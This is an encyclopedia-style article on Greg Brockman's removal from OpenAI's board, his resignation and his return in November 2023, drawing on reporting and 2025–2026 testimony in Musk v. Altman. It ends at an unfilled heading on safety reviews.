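# Greg Brockman in the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis: removal, resignation and return

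## From removal to return, 17 to 29 November 2023

Greg Brockman is an American software engineer and a co-founder of OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In the autumn of 2023 he was OpenAI's president and the chair of its board. On Friday 17 November four of his fellow directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Brockman from the board, though they wanted him to stay on as president. He resigned the same day. By Sunday night he and Altman were set to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, to lead a research group. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow them, and on 21 November the board agreed to Altman's return. Brockman also returned as president, but did not regain his board seat.

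Brockman was the first chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe before he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015. He ran technology there too, and became president in May 2022. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, called this "a new role" that combined Brockman's own coding with company strategy, and said Brockman was then busy training the flagship AI systems. Altman listed departments or projects for the three other executives in the notice, including Mira Murati, the new chief technology officer, but none for Brockman.

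The charity stayed in charge when OpenAI began to take investors' money. In March 2019 it set up a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn a return only up to a cap. For the first round of investors the cap was 100 times what they had put in, and anything above it would go to the charity. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and another founder, wrote the announcement, OpenAI (2019), which set out the arrangement under which Brockman later lost his board seat. The charity's board controlled the company, whose first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, its statement of mission, even at investors' expense. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Microsoft invested in 2019, 2021 and 2023, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported, but it had no vote on the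 board.

### The board and the vote

By November 2023 the nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC noted in *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* that the board was unusually small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. Marissa Mayer, the former head of Yahoo, said at the time that most companies of OpenAI's size and consequence have 8 to 15 directors.

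According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, bylaws from January 2016 allowed a majority of the directors to add or remove a board member by written consent, without holding a formal meeting or warning the person concerned.

Sutskever and the three independent directors held four of the board's six votes, the minimum needed for a majority to remove Altman and Brockman. If Sutskever had not sided with the independent directors, the board would have split three to three and both men would have stayed.

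Earlier in 2023, the same four directors would not have had enough votes for the removals. The tax filing for 2021, which Loeber reproduces in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, lists ten directors, one of whom, Holden Karnofsky, resigned that autumn. The other nine were the six directors of November 2023 plus the venture capitalist Reid Hoffman, the technology investor Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd. Those three all left during 2023 and had not been replaced by November. A majority of nine is five, so the four would have been one vote short. If any two of the three had stayed and declined to join in, they could have blocked the removals, because four votes are a majority on a board of seven but not on a board of eight. It is not known how they would have voted.

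Much of the evidence about what followed comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which the main participants, including Brockman, testified under oath. Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018, accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission. On 18 May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, so the jury did not rule on the removals.

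### 17 November

Brockman posted his account of the day on X that night, and Axios reprinted it in *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023). According to the account, Sutskever texted Altman on Thursday evening asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined the video call, where the whole board was present except Brockman, its chair. Sutskever told Altman that he was being fired and that the news would be public very soon.

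At 12:19 p.m. Sutskever texted Brockman to ask for a quick call, and at 12:23 he sent a link. On the call Brockman learned that Altman had been fired and that he himself had been removed from the board, but that he was "vital to the company" and would keep his role. OpenAI published its announcement at around the same time. As far as Brockman knew, the management team heard shortly afterwards, except for Murati, who had known since the night before and was to be interim chief executive. A person familiar with the situation told Axios that Microsoft found out about a minute before the public.

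Brockman witnessed only part of this himself. He received the 12:19 text and the 12:23 link, but he was not on the noon call, so his account of it comes from Altman. He wrote that the two of them were "still trying to figure out exactly what happened". His version and the board's largely agree on what he would lose and keep.

The directors removed Brockman from the board as well as from the chair, but the wording of their announcement has misled people since. The announcement (OpenAI, 2023) said that he "will be stepping down as chairman of the board" and would remain at the company, reporting to the chief executive. This could easily suggest that he had given up the chair voluntarily and kept an ordinary seat. However, the announcement listed only Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as directors, so Brockman no longer had a vote. The directors said they dismissed Altman because he had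 not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no reason for removing Brockman.

Brockman would now have reported to Murati as chief executive, but he resigned instead. In a message to employees that he also posted on X, he wrote, "Based on today's news, i quit" (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*). The message went out before the longer account of the day. *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out* (Giles, 2023) had reported the resignation by 5:22 p.m. California time, five hours after the call.

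The board removed Brockman as a director, which also ended his role as chair, and he then resigned as president. Accounts that say he resigned as chair are mistaken, because he had already lost that position. Piedmont Exedra, in its report of the trial, also wrongly said that the board fired both Altman and Brockman. The directors fired only Altman. They had hoped to keep Brockman, and had already made their announcement public when he declined to stay.

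### The weekend and the Microsoft offer

Three researchers quit the same day. Data Center Dynamics, citing The Information, named them as Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years.

Brockman had closed his Friday post with the words "Greater things coming soon." The first idea was to start a new company with Altman. The venture is known mainly through others' efforts to prevent it, especially those of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Nadella testified in May 2026 that he had feared a mass departure from OpenAI, especially once Brockman decided to leave with Altman. According to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, he tried to hire both men and to stop them from founding an AI company or joining Google or Musk's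 firm xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. Microsoft had by then committed billions of dollars to OpenAI (Courthouse News put its investments at $13 billion over five years), and a rival company founded by Altman and Brockman could have hired away the people that investment depended on.

For much of the weekend a simple return looked possible. Investors, Microsoft among them, objected to Altman's dismissal, and the board seemed open to having him back, as OODA Loop summarised the events. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's office to negotiate. Altman posted a photograph of himself there wearing a visitor's badge. That night, however, the board told staff that he would not be returning. The directors replaced Murati, who had been working to rehire both men, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third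 chief executive in three days. (The directors also approached Anthropic, a rival laboratory, about a merger, and nothing came of it.)

Nadella announced on X at 11:53 p.m. California time on 19 November that Altman and Brockman, with colleagues, would be joining Microsoft "to lead a new advanced AI research team" (Nadella, 2023). He wrote that Microsoft would move quickly to give them the resources they needed. He also reaffirmed the partnership with OpenAI and said he looked forward to getting to know Shear. The post's timestamp is 7:53 a.m. UTC on 20 November, so both dates appear in accounts of the announcement.

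Brockman announced in a post that Pachocki, Madry and Sidor would join him and Altman in leading the new group, B99.9 FM reported in *600 employees of OpenAI protest ouster of ex-CEO Sam Altman*.

The offer soon grew beyond a research team. On Monday, OpenAI's employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI, in a new subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Nadella had not mentioned this in his post, but it fits his later testimony. The American Bazaar reported from the trial that Microsoft had completed the legal work for such a subsidiary within 24 hours. The plan therefore had some substance, and employees who walked out in protest that Monday had jobs available at Microsoft.

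### The employee letter

In their letter to the board on 20 November, employees told the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and complained that the board had replaced Murati against the company's interests within two days of appointing her. They also alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's senior managers that letting the company perish "would be consistent with the mission". *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, Wired's report on the letter, includes this passage. It is the signatories' account of what the directors had said, written during the dispute.

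6abc's *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* quotes the employees as writing that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman and Brockman. They said they would do so "imminently" unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors and all the existing directors then resigned. They also wanted the board to reverse its decision on Altman.

Signature counts differ because people kept signing all day. B99.9 FM's headline gave 600, a post in Search Engine Journal's running timeline gave 701 of 778 (90%), and many later accounts give 745 of 770. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) has the most useful count because it includes a time. It reports that 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of Monday 20 November.

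One of the signatories was Sutskever, who had delivered the news to both men three days before. He wrote that he had never intended to harm OpenAI and would do everything he could to reunite the company. His change of side did not by itself reverse the board's decisions, because D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were still a majority of the four remaining members. They had needed his vote on Friday, when Altman and Brockman were also on the board, but no longer did. The three held out through Monday and could legally have held out longer, but a board vote could not stop employees from leaving.

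### The terms of return

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced "an agreement in principle" for Altman to return as chief executive with a new initial board, as PBS reported in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). The sentence announcing the agreement did not mention Brockman. That evening, Nadella wrote that he had talked with Altman and Brockman, and that all three agreed the two men had "a key role to play" at OpenAI alongside its leadership team. Microsoft published his comments in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), along with a post in which Altman said that joining Microsoft had clearly been the best path when he chose it on Sunday evening, and that the new board and Nadella's support now made a return possible.

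The planned Microsoft research group under Altman and Brockman never formed, and OpenAI's staff never transferred there. The headlines of 20 November that Microsoft was hiring Altman were premature. Altman later described the move to Microsoft as a fallback, telling employees that its executives had been ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

The return became official on 29 November, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. Most of the terms appear in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, two messages to staff from Altman and Taylor that OpenAI released that day. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair; Lawrence Summers, an economist; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the removals to keep a seat. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the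 board, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained his seat. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. Taylor promised that an independent committee would oversee a review of recent events. In December that committee, made up of Taylor and Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review.

OpenAI announced on X that afternoon, in a post Altman (2023) shared, that Brockman was returning as president and Murati as chief technology officer. What Brockman would do as president was less clear. "Greg and I are partners in running this company," Altman wrote to the staff, adding that they had "never quite figured out how to communicate that on the org chart". He then set out three immediate priorities. He would work on research and safety with Murati and on products with three other executives, while the new directors would handle governance. He did not mention Brockman in any of the three.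 Brockman's position was much the same as it had been since 2022, close to the chief executive and with no department of his own, except that he no longer chaired the board to which the chief executive answered.

Altman also told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. That was true by 29 November, because Brockman, Pachocki, Madry and Sidor had all returned after resigning.

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the WilmerHale review, but Brockman has not. OpenAI's *Our structure*, which describes the company as reorganised in October 2025, lists eight directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Courthouse News also counted eight during the trial in May 2026. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to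 its board as an IPO looms*). The Chinese financial news site 金融界 put the enlarged board at ten (*OpenAI新增两名金融资深董事，董事会扩至10人，IPO步伐再加快*, 2026), which matches the earlier eight plus the two newcomers, without Brockman.

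## The board's case for removing Altman and Brockman

In their announcement of 17 November, the directors accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", without giving an example, and made no accusation against Brockman. In a second statement, on 19 November, they wrote that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. That passage also named only Altman. Their reasons for removing Brockman therefore have to be found in what colleagues had told them privately, much of which emerged later through reporting and Musk v. Altman.

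### The case against Altman

Toner has said more about the decision in public than the other directors. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the goal had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission" (Fortune, 2023). By May 2024 she was blunter, saying that "outright lying" had made it impossible to trust Altman, according to Lawler, in *Former OpenAI board member explains why they fired Sam Altman*. As one example, she said the directors "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

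Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, gives a longer list of incidents. Al-Sibai reports in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* that Hagey's account is based on dozens of interviews with insiders. The blogger thezvi summarised her findings in *OpenAI #12* and sided with the board. By Hagey's account, Altman did not tell the directors that he personally owned OpenAI's investment fund, an arrangement he called temporary and for tax purposes. He also allegedly misled colleagues about safety reviews.

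The incident that most directly involved the board concerned Toner's seat. Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI, and Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over it. According to Hagey, McCauley had not said this. If Toner had left, the three directors who worked at OpenAI would have outnumbered the independent directors by three to two. thezvi considered this incident alone enough reason to dismiss Altman. The allegation also fits the board's public wording better than the others do, because it describes a chief executive misleading one director about another.

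In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said he wrote the Altman memo after he had told the independent directors about his concerns and one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. On the first of its 52 pages, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He testified that Murati had given him most or all of the screenshots. He thought the board should dismiss Altman.

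One section concerned Jakub Pachocki, who later resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In Hagey's version, Altman had promised each of them that he could direct research, OpenAI lost months of work as a result, and Sutskever then began looking for a way to replace Altman.

Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email that could be opened only for a limited time, because he was afraid it would leak. He testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also left out Brockman, the board's chair, who therefore did not know that the other four directors besides Altman, including Sutskever, were considering dismissing the chief executive. Sutskever had been thinking about a change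 for at least a year. He said he had waited until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which became true only after directors left in 2023.

In April 2026, The New Yorker published a long investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had obtained memos by several OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who later co-founded Anthropic. The reporters described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Farrow said they had obtained more than 200 pages of documents and interviewed more than 100 people. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reported that they concluded the case had not depended on any single quarrel or policy disagreement.

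The directors' case rested on many incidents, some of them small, which helps to explain why the announcement was so vague. Sutskever said he had meant the memo to "paint a picture" from many pieces of evidence. Such a case may persuade someone who reads all 52 pages, but it is difficult to put in a press release. Murati later supported part of the case under oath, answering "no" when lawyers asked whether Altman had told her the truth about legal clearance for a new model (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

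### What the directors had heard about Brockman

Sutskever confirmed in the same deposition that he had written a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board. Hagey reported that it alleged bullying, and Musk's lawyer raised its criticism of Brockman as a manager at the 2026 trial. Little else about the memo is public, and it is not clear whom Brockman allegedly bullied, how many incidents Sutskever described or who told him about them.

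The text does not appear to have been made public. Sutskever testified that his lawyers had a copy. Musk's lawyers complained at the end of the deposition that they had never received it, and Sutskever's lawyer replied that they had never asked for it. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* does not list it among the exhibits released on 29 and 30 April 2026, though most of those date from OpenAI's early years. Without the text, nobody outside the case can tell whether the bullying allegation was serious or well supported.

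Brockman also appears in the Altman memo. Sutskever included a screenshot of text messages between Brockman and Altman, which he thought he had got from Murati. He also wrote that, as he understood it, Brockman "was essentially fired from Stripe". Murati had told him this, and he did not check it with Brockman. The claim is very weak evidence about Brockman's time at Stripe, but it shows that the independent directors were reading criticism of their chair in both documents.

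The most specific complaint about Brockman's conduct came from Murati. According to Hagey, Brockman reported to her but went around her to Altman whenever he disagreed with her. Murati blamed Altman's management style. When she complained to Altman, he began bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings and continued until she said she would not take her feedback to the board. The Altman memo has a section headed "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", which seems to concern the same meetings.

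Murati had previously objected to being bypassed. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman, she asked him to bring his concerns to her directly. "I don't want to find out from others," she wrote, and said his habit undermined the company's leadership. She testified that her concerns were "completely management related".

If Hagey is right about who reported to whom, Brockman answered to Murati, Murati answered to Altman, and Altman answered to a board that Brockman chaired. Murati could not easily overrule a subordinate who was both her boss's ally and the chair of the board. Altman could have told Brockman to settle disagreements with her, but by her account he did not.

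While Amodei was still at OpenAI, he wanted to run all of its research and to have Brockman fired. Sutskever cited this in the Altman memo as an example of Altman setting people against each other, because Altman had neither accepted nor rejected Amodei's conditions. At the deposition, Sutskever said he did not know the conditions precisely but had an overall sense that they were unfair. He said Altman should have rejected them outright. So Sutskever, who also wrote the Brockman memo, thought Brockman had been in the right on that occasion, or at least that Amodei had asked for too much, which weakens the episode as evidence against Brockman.

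### Why the board took Brockman's seat

If the directors believed Murati, they had good reason to want a different chair. A chair is supposed to lead the board in overseeing the chief executive, and they could have concluded that Brockman was too close to Altman to do that. Brockman relied on Altman's support in disputes with his own manager, and he could hardly have led an inquiry into complaints that were partly about himself.

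This is a reconstruction. None of the four directors appears to have given it publicly as the reason.

The other four directors did not need to remove Brockman to control the board, since they could outvote him four to one once Altman was gone. They could also have taken the chair from him and left him an ordinary seat. Removing him entirely kept him out of the discussions about Altman's successor. That may have been their reason, since he would probably have opposed them and could have passed on what he heard.

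In September 2017, during negotiations over control of a planned for-profit company, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Altman that they had not "been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process" and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The Verge includes the email in its list of exhibits. Six years later, Sutskever was collecting evidence to have Altman dismissed, but Brockman, according to Murati, was taking his disputes to Altman to settle.

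The decision to keep Brockman as president is harder to defend. The directors removed him from the board, where he supervised Altman, but left him in the job where he worked with the people he had allegedly bullied. If they believed the Brockman memo, this did little to protect those people. If they did not believe it, or thought the incidents minor, it cannot have been much of a reason for removing him from the board.

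The plan can be read as a solution to Murati's complaint that Brockman could go over her head. With Altman gone, Brockman off the board and Murati as chief executive, he would have had nobody to go to. The directors would also have kept an engineer who said they had told him he was vital to the company. A former employee who had left before the crisis told Fortune (2024), "With no Greg, it’s a very different company." But the plan required Brockman to accept a lower position under a manager he had been bypassing, on the day the board dismissed his closest ally, and he resigned within hours.

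In 2024, after Brockman's return, Murati was again dealing with complaints about his leadership style, according to a separate report in Fortune (2024). Her spokesperson denied that management struggles played any part in her decision to leave that September. The report suggests that the directors had identified a real problem, but we can't tell from it whether their solution would have worked, because Altman was back in charge by then.

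### Murati's change of sides

The biggest weakness in the plan was its reliance on Murati. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and she was now supposed to reassure the staff as interim chief executive. On 16 November, the day before they told Altman, the four directors signed the papers dismissing him and appointing her. According to Hagey, they were counting on her support. They also felt unable to reveal how much of their information had come from her, so they could not answer the staff's demands for an explanation.

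Murati did not endorse the decision. Toner testified that Murati was unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" what it had done. Toner thought Murati was best placed to persuade the company herself, since the staff trusted her and she knew what she had told the directors.

Hagey reported that when the directors asked Murati to take over, they did not tell her why they had dismissed Altman. They had explained their reasons to her by the end of the weekend. In one of the 78 text messages she and Altman exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". The explanation did not persuade her. She had already tried to rehire Altman, and she told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this". She was the first to sign the employee letter, and she later told Microsoft's chief technology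 officer that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

Toner called Murati "remarkably passive" after the dismissal and said she had seemed uninterested in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it. Field reported from the trial that Toner testified Murati had been waiting to see how the wind would blow, without realising that "she was the wind".

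Murati gave her own explanation in a Bloomberg interview on 4 June 2026, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter*. She said the board had asked for her feedback and she stood by what she had told it. She had agreed to be interim chief executive, but then realised that the decision was "potentially catastrophic for the company" and felt she had to act quickly. The interviewer read her Toner's remark about the wind and asked what would have happened if she had not acted. "I think quite likely OpenAI would have imploded," she replied. She said that, looking back, she would have asked more about the transition plan, and that there had not been one. According to The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance*, she avoided a question about whether she still trusted Altman.

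Murati's two positions are compatible, because a person can think a chief executive manages badly and still think that dismissing him overnight will wreck the company. She also has a point about the transition, since the directors gave her less than a day's notice. But Murati did not answer Toner's main complaint, which was that she let the staff believe the board had acted without good reason when she had provided many of the reasons herself.

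The directors share the blame, because they could have found out before 17 November whether she would defend the decision in public. They also had no other senior managers ready to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that Karen Hao, whose book *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with some 90 current and former employees, puts much of the responsibility for the failure on Sutskever and Murati. In Hao's account, the two acted too slowly and did not win over key executives. Brockman, a founder whom the board wanted to keep, would have been an obvious executive to approach, but he learned of the plan only after the directors had carried it out.

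## Brockman's case against the board

In May 2026, Brockman told the jury in Musk v. Altman that he had learned of his removal from the board on an eight-minute call, and that nobody on the call gave him a reason. According to The Verge's *The blip* (2026), he said the board's actions "felt wrong" to him and called them "wrongly conceived, wrongly executed."

That last phrase contains two complaints, that the directors had no good reason to remove him and Altman and that they did it unfairly. A board can have good reason to remove someone and still do it unfairly, so each complaint needs its own evidence.

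Brockman has a strong case that the board treated him unfairly. He was its chairman, yet the other directors dismissed the company's chief executive without telling him. None of them appears to have asked Brockman about the complaints against him before the vote. By his account, they did not tell him what the complaints were on the call, so he had no chance to answer them. They also wanted him to stay on as president, which made it even harder for him to work out why he had lost his board seat.

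### How the directors reached their decision

Sutskever, who had voted for the removals, supported much of this in his October 2025 deposition. When Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked him to assess the process that led up to the removals, he said it was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

Sutskever had also checked very little of what he wrote in the Altman memo. The memo named several people who could have confirmed or denied what Murati had told him. One was Diane Yoon, who had sat in on the meetings that the memo treated as retaliation against Murati, but he never asked Yoon about them. Another was Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive. According to the memo, the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out of an earlier job for similar behaviour. Murati had told Sutskever this after a conversation with Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with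 Lightcap.

The memo also suggested that the directors talk to two more colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever testified that he had never discussed this suggestion with the other directors and did not know whether anyone had followed it up.

The memo's claim that Brockman had effectively lost his job at Stripe also came from Murati. When Eddy asked Sutskever why he had not checked it with Brockman, he said, "It didn't occur to me," and added that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him. Brockman gives a different account in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He says that by 2015 Stripe was going to work with or without him, and he wanted to start a company. Patrick Collison, one of Stripe's founders, then sent him to Altman for advice, hoping Altman would persuade him to stay. This is only Brockman's word, but Sutskever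 could have tested the memo's claim by asking Brockman or Collison.

These admissions most weaken the claims that Sutskever had heard second-hand. He seems to accept this, since he testified that second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation" and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was.

Brockman's arguments weaken Murati's account of her own working life much less. She knew firsthand that Brockman went over her head to Altman, so a director who believed her about that was relying on a direct witness, though one with a grievance. Sutskever also had some direct experience, from the dispute involving Pachocki. The case against Altman is therefore weaker than the 52 pages made it look, but it still has support. The case against Brockman is harder to judge, because it is not known how much of the Brockman memo described things Sutskever had seen for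 himself.

Sutskever had some reason to help OpenAI. He still held a financial stake in it and thought it was probably paying his lawyers. Eddy represented both OpenAI and Brockman. But Sutskever's admissions are probably reliable, because they embarrass him more than anyone else, and he also confirmed in the deposition that he had wanted the board to dismiss Altman, which did not help Eddy's clients.

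The directors had a reason not to warn Brockman, since anything he knew might well have reached Altman. But this only justifies their silence before the vote. By the time of the call the decision was final, and they could have outlined the complaints to him. Perhaps they worried that even an outline would point to Murati. That would explain why they said so little, but it would not make it fair to Brockman.

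As chair, Brockman shared responsibility with the other directors for the board's inexperience. The board had lost three members in 2023 and replaced none of them.

### The WilmerHale review

The WilmerHale review is the closest thing to an independent judgment on whether the directors had good reason to act. It covered the removal of Brockman and Altman from the board and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. The firm's lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. Sutskever was one of the people they interviewed. He testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

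In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings, which largely supports the complaint about procedure. The firm found that the directors had acted on "an abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, carrying out a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns.

The findings on substance are more mixed. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion" when they dismissed Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can replace a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not oblige it to, so the second finding does not show that the dismissal was wrong. The firm also found that the announcement of 17 November had accurately described the directors' reasons. That makes it unlikely that they used the complaint about candour to hide another motive, but it does not establish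 whether Altman had misled them.

The published summary contains very little about Brockman, and none of its findings explains his removal, which WilmerHale had to examine. The findings about a breakdown in trust and about conduct name only Altman. The closest the summary comes to an explanation is a statement that the directors believed they would "mitigate internal management challenges". Murati's complaint about Brockman would fit that description, but so would several complaints about Altman.

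Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the prior board "and Sam and Greg", according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. But he also called it "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman", as quoted in OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). It is therefore unclear whether WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Brockman too, let alone why.

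In its statement, OpenAI also expressed "full confidence" in both men. This was the new board's own judgment, not a finding of the review, and the board made it after Taylor and Summers had seen the findings. It still carries some weight. Taylor said that "we have unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. If he was speaking for the whole board, that included D'Angelo, who had voted to remove them both less than four months before. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about the two men, or he may have decided that OpenAI could not manage without them. The board also gave Altman his seat back but did not give Brockman his, and OpenAI did not explain the difference in the statement.

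The main objection to the review is that OpenAI never released the full report. The summary came from Taylor and Summers, who were also recommending that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. They had an obvious interest in settling the matter. Outsiders cannot see what witnesses said about Brockman or whether the lawyers investigated the alleged bullying. The review therefore neither clears him nor shows that the directors were right to remove him.

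Brockman has conceded part of the directors' case. In his 2026 Stratechery interview, he was careful not to blame anyone by name for November 2023. He said that "interpersonal tensions" had built up and that "we had not sufficiently gotten ahead of" them. He also said that OpenAI had carried "a lot of management debt" a couple of years earlier. According to WilmerHale, the directors thought they were solving a similar problem. Brockman did not mention any complaints about his own behaviour.

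If there were serious tensions among OpenAI's managers, the board had a reason to act, but Brockman can argue that dismissing Altman was the wrong remedy. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave over the following days, which is good evidence for his view. The directors had badly misjudged how staff would react. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

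### Brockman's own interests

In The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026), Lopatto wondered whether Brockman or Musk was the more reliable witness, and decided it would depend on which of them other witnesses and documents supported. Sutskever and WilmerHale both support Brockman on procedure. But his claim that the decision itself was wrong rests much more on his own judgment, so what he stood to gain or lose matters.

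Brockman had a personal reason to reject the directors' judgment, because some of the complaints they had heard were about him. At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, pointed out that Brockman had lost his board seat shortly after Sutskever wrote the Brockman memo, Lopatto and Field reported. The timing makes a connection plausible, but it does not show that the criticism was fair or how much it mattered to the other three directors.

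Brockman was also judging the board's decision without knowing the grounds for it. He testified that Nadella called him after the removals to ask whether something terrible had happened, and that he said no. He could honestly say he knew of nothing terrible, but he had no way of knowing what the directors had read.

Brockman's loyalty to Altman was plain by the next morning. Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, the page for a podcast interview with him, describes how planning began that morning at Altman's house for a backup company called "Phoenix". Someone that close to Altman was likely to take his side whatever the evidence, but Brockman had also worked with Altman for eight years and may have known him better than the independent directors did.

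At least one of the directors may also have had a personal interest. Toner published an article in October 2023 that Sutskever, in his testimony, called "not far from obviously inappropriate". He testified that he had discussed with Altman whether she should be asked to leave the board over it, and that at one point he had supported the idea. Those discussions took place only weeks before Toner voted to remove Altman. If she knew about them, she had something to gain from his departure. This does not make her reasons false, but Brockman can fairly raise it as an objection to the process.

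Molo also questioned Brockman about money. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, which made him one of its largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Molo asked why he had not donated most of it to OpenAI's charity, and pressed him on a line from his private 2017 journal: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman called the journal a "stream of thought" in which he tried to puzzle things out, and said it contained contradictory statements, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The entry shows that he had thought about becoming very rich, but it was six years old by the time of the crisis and has no direct bearing on his quarrel with the board.

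The $30 billion value of Brockman's stake dates from May 2026, and the stake was almost certainly worth far less when he resigned in November 2023. KTVU's *Live updates* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion when the trial ended, more than ten times the $80 billion reported in November 2023. Brockman's share of the company may also have changed in between, and it is not clear how much less his stake was worth when he resigned.

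Even a much smaller stake would have given Brockman a reason to want OpenAI to prosper, but financial interest does not explain what he did on 17 November. If he had cared mainly about protecting his investment, it would have been safer to accept the directors' offer and stay on as president. Instead he resigned and started planning a company that would have competed with OpenAI. He may have hoped that his departure would force the board to back down, but he could hardly have known that afternoon that almost all the staff would threaten to follow him.

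Money is a better reason for caution about what Brockman said in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Musk was asking the court to unwind OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company and remove Altman and Brockman from leadership. Brockman stood to lose his job, and possibly much of his fortune, if the case went badly, so it helped him to describe the decision of the directors who had removed him as "wrongly conceived".

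## Whether the dispute was about AI safety, and who controlled OpenAI

Brockman told Stratechery in a 2026 interview that the causes of the crisis were "not the more interesting technological things". Toner has also rejected a 2023 theory that a technical advance had frightened the directors into acting, Hetzner reported. The directors' complaints involving safety were mostly about whether Altman had told the truth about safety reviews, and much less about whether any particular model was dangerous.

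### The allegations about safety reviews

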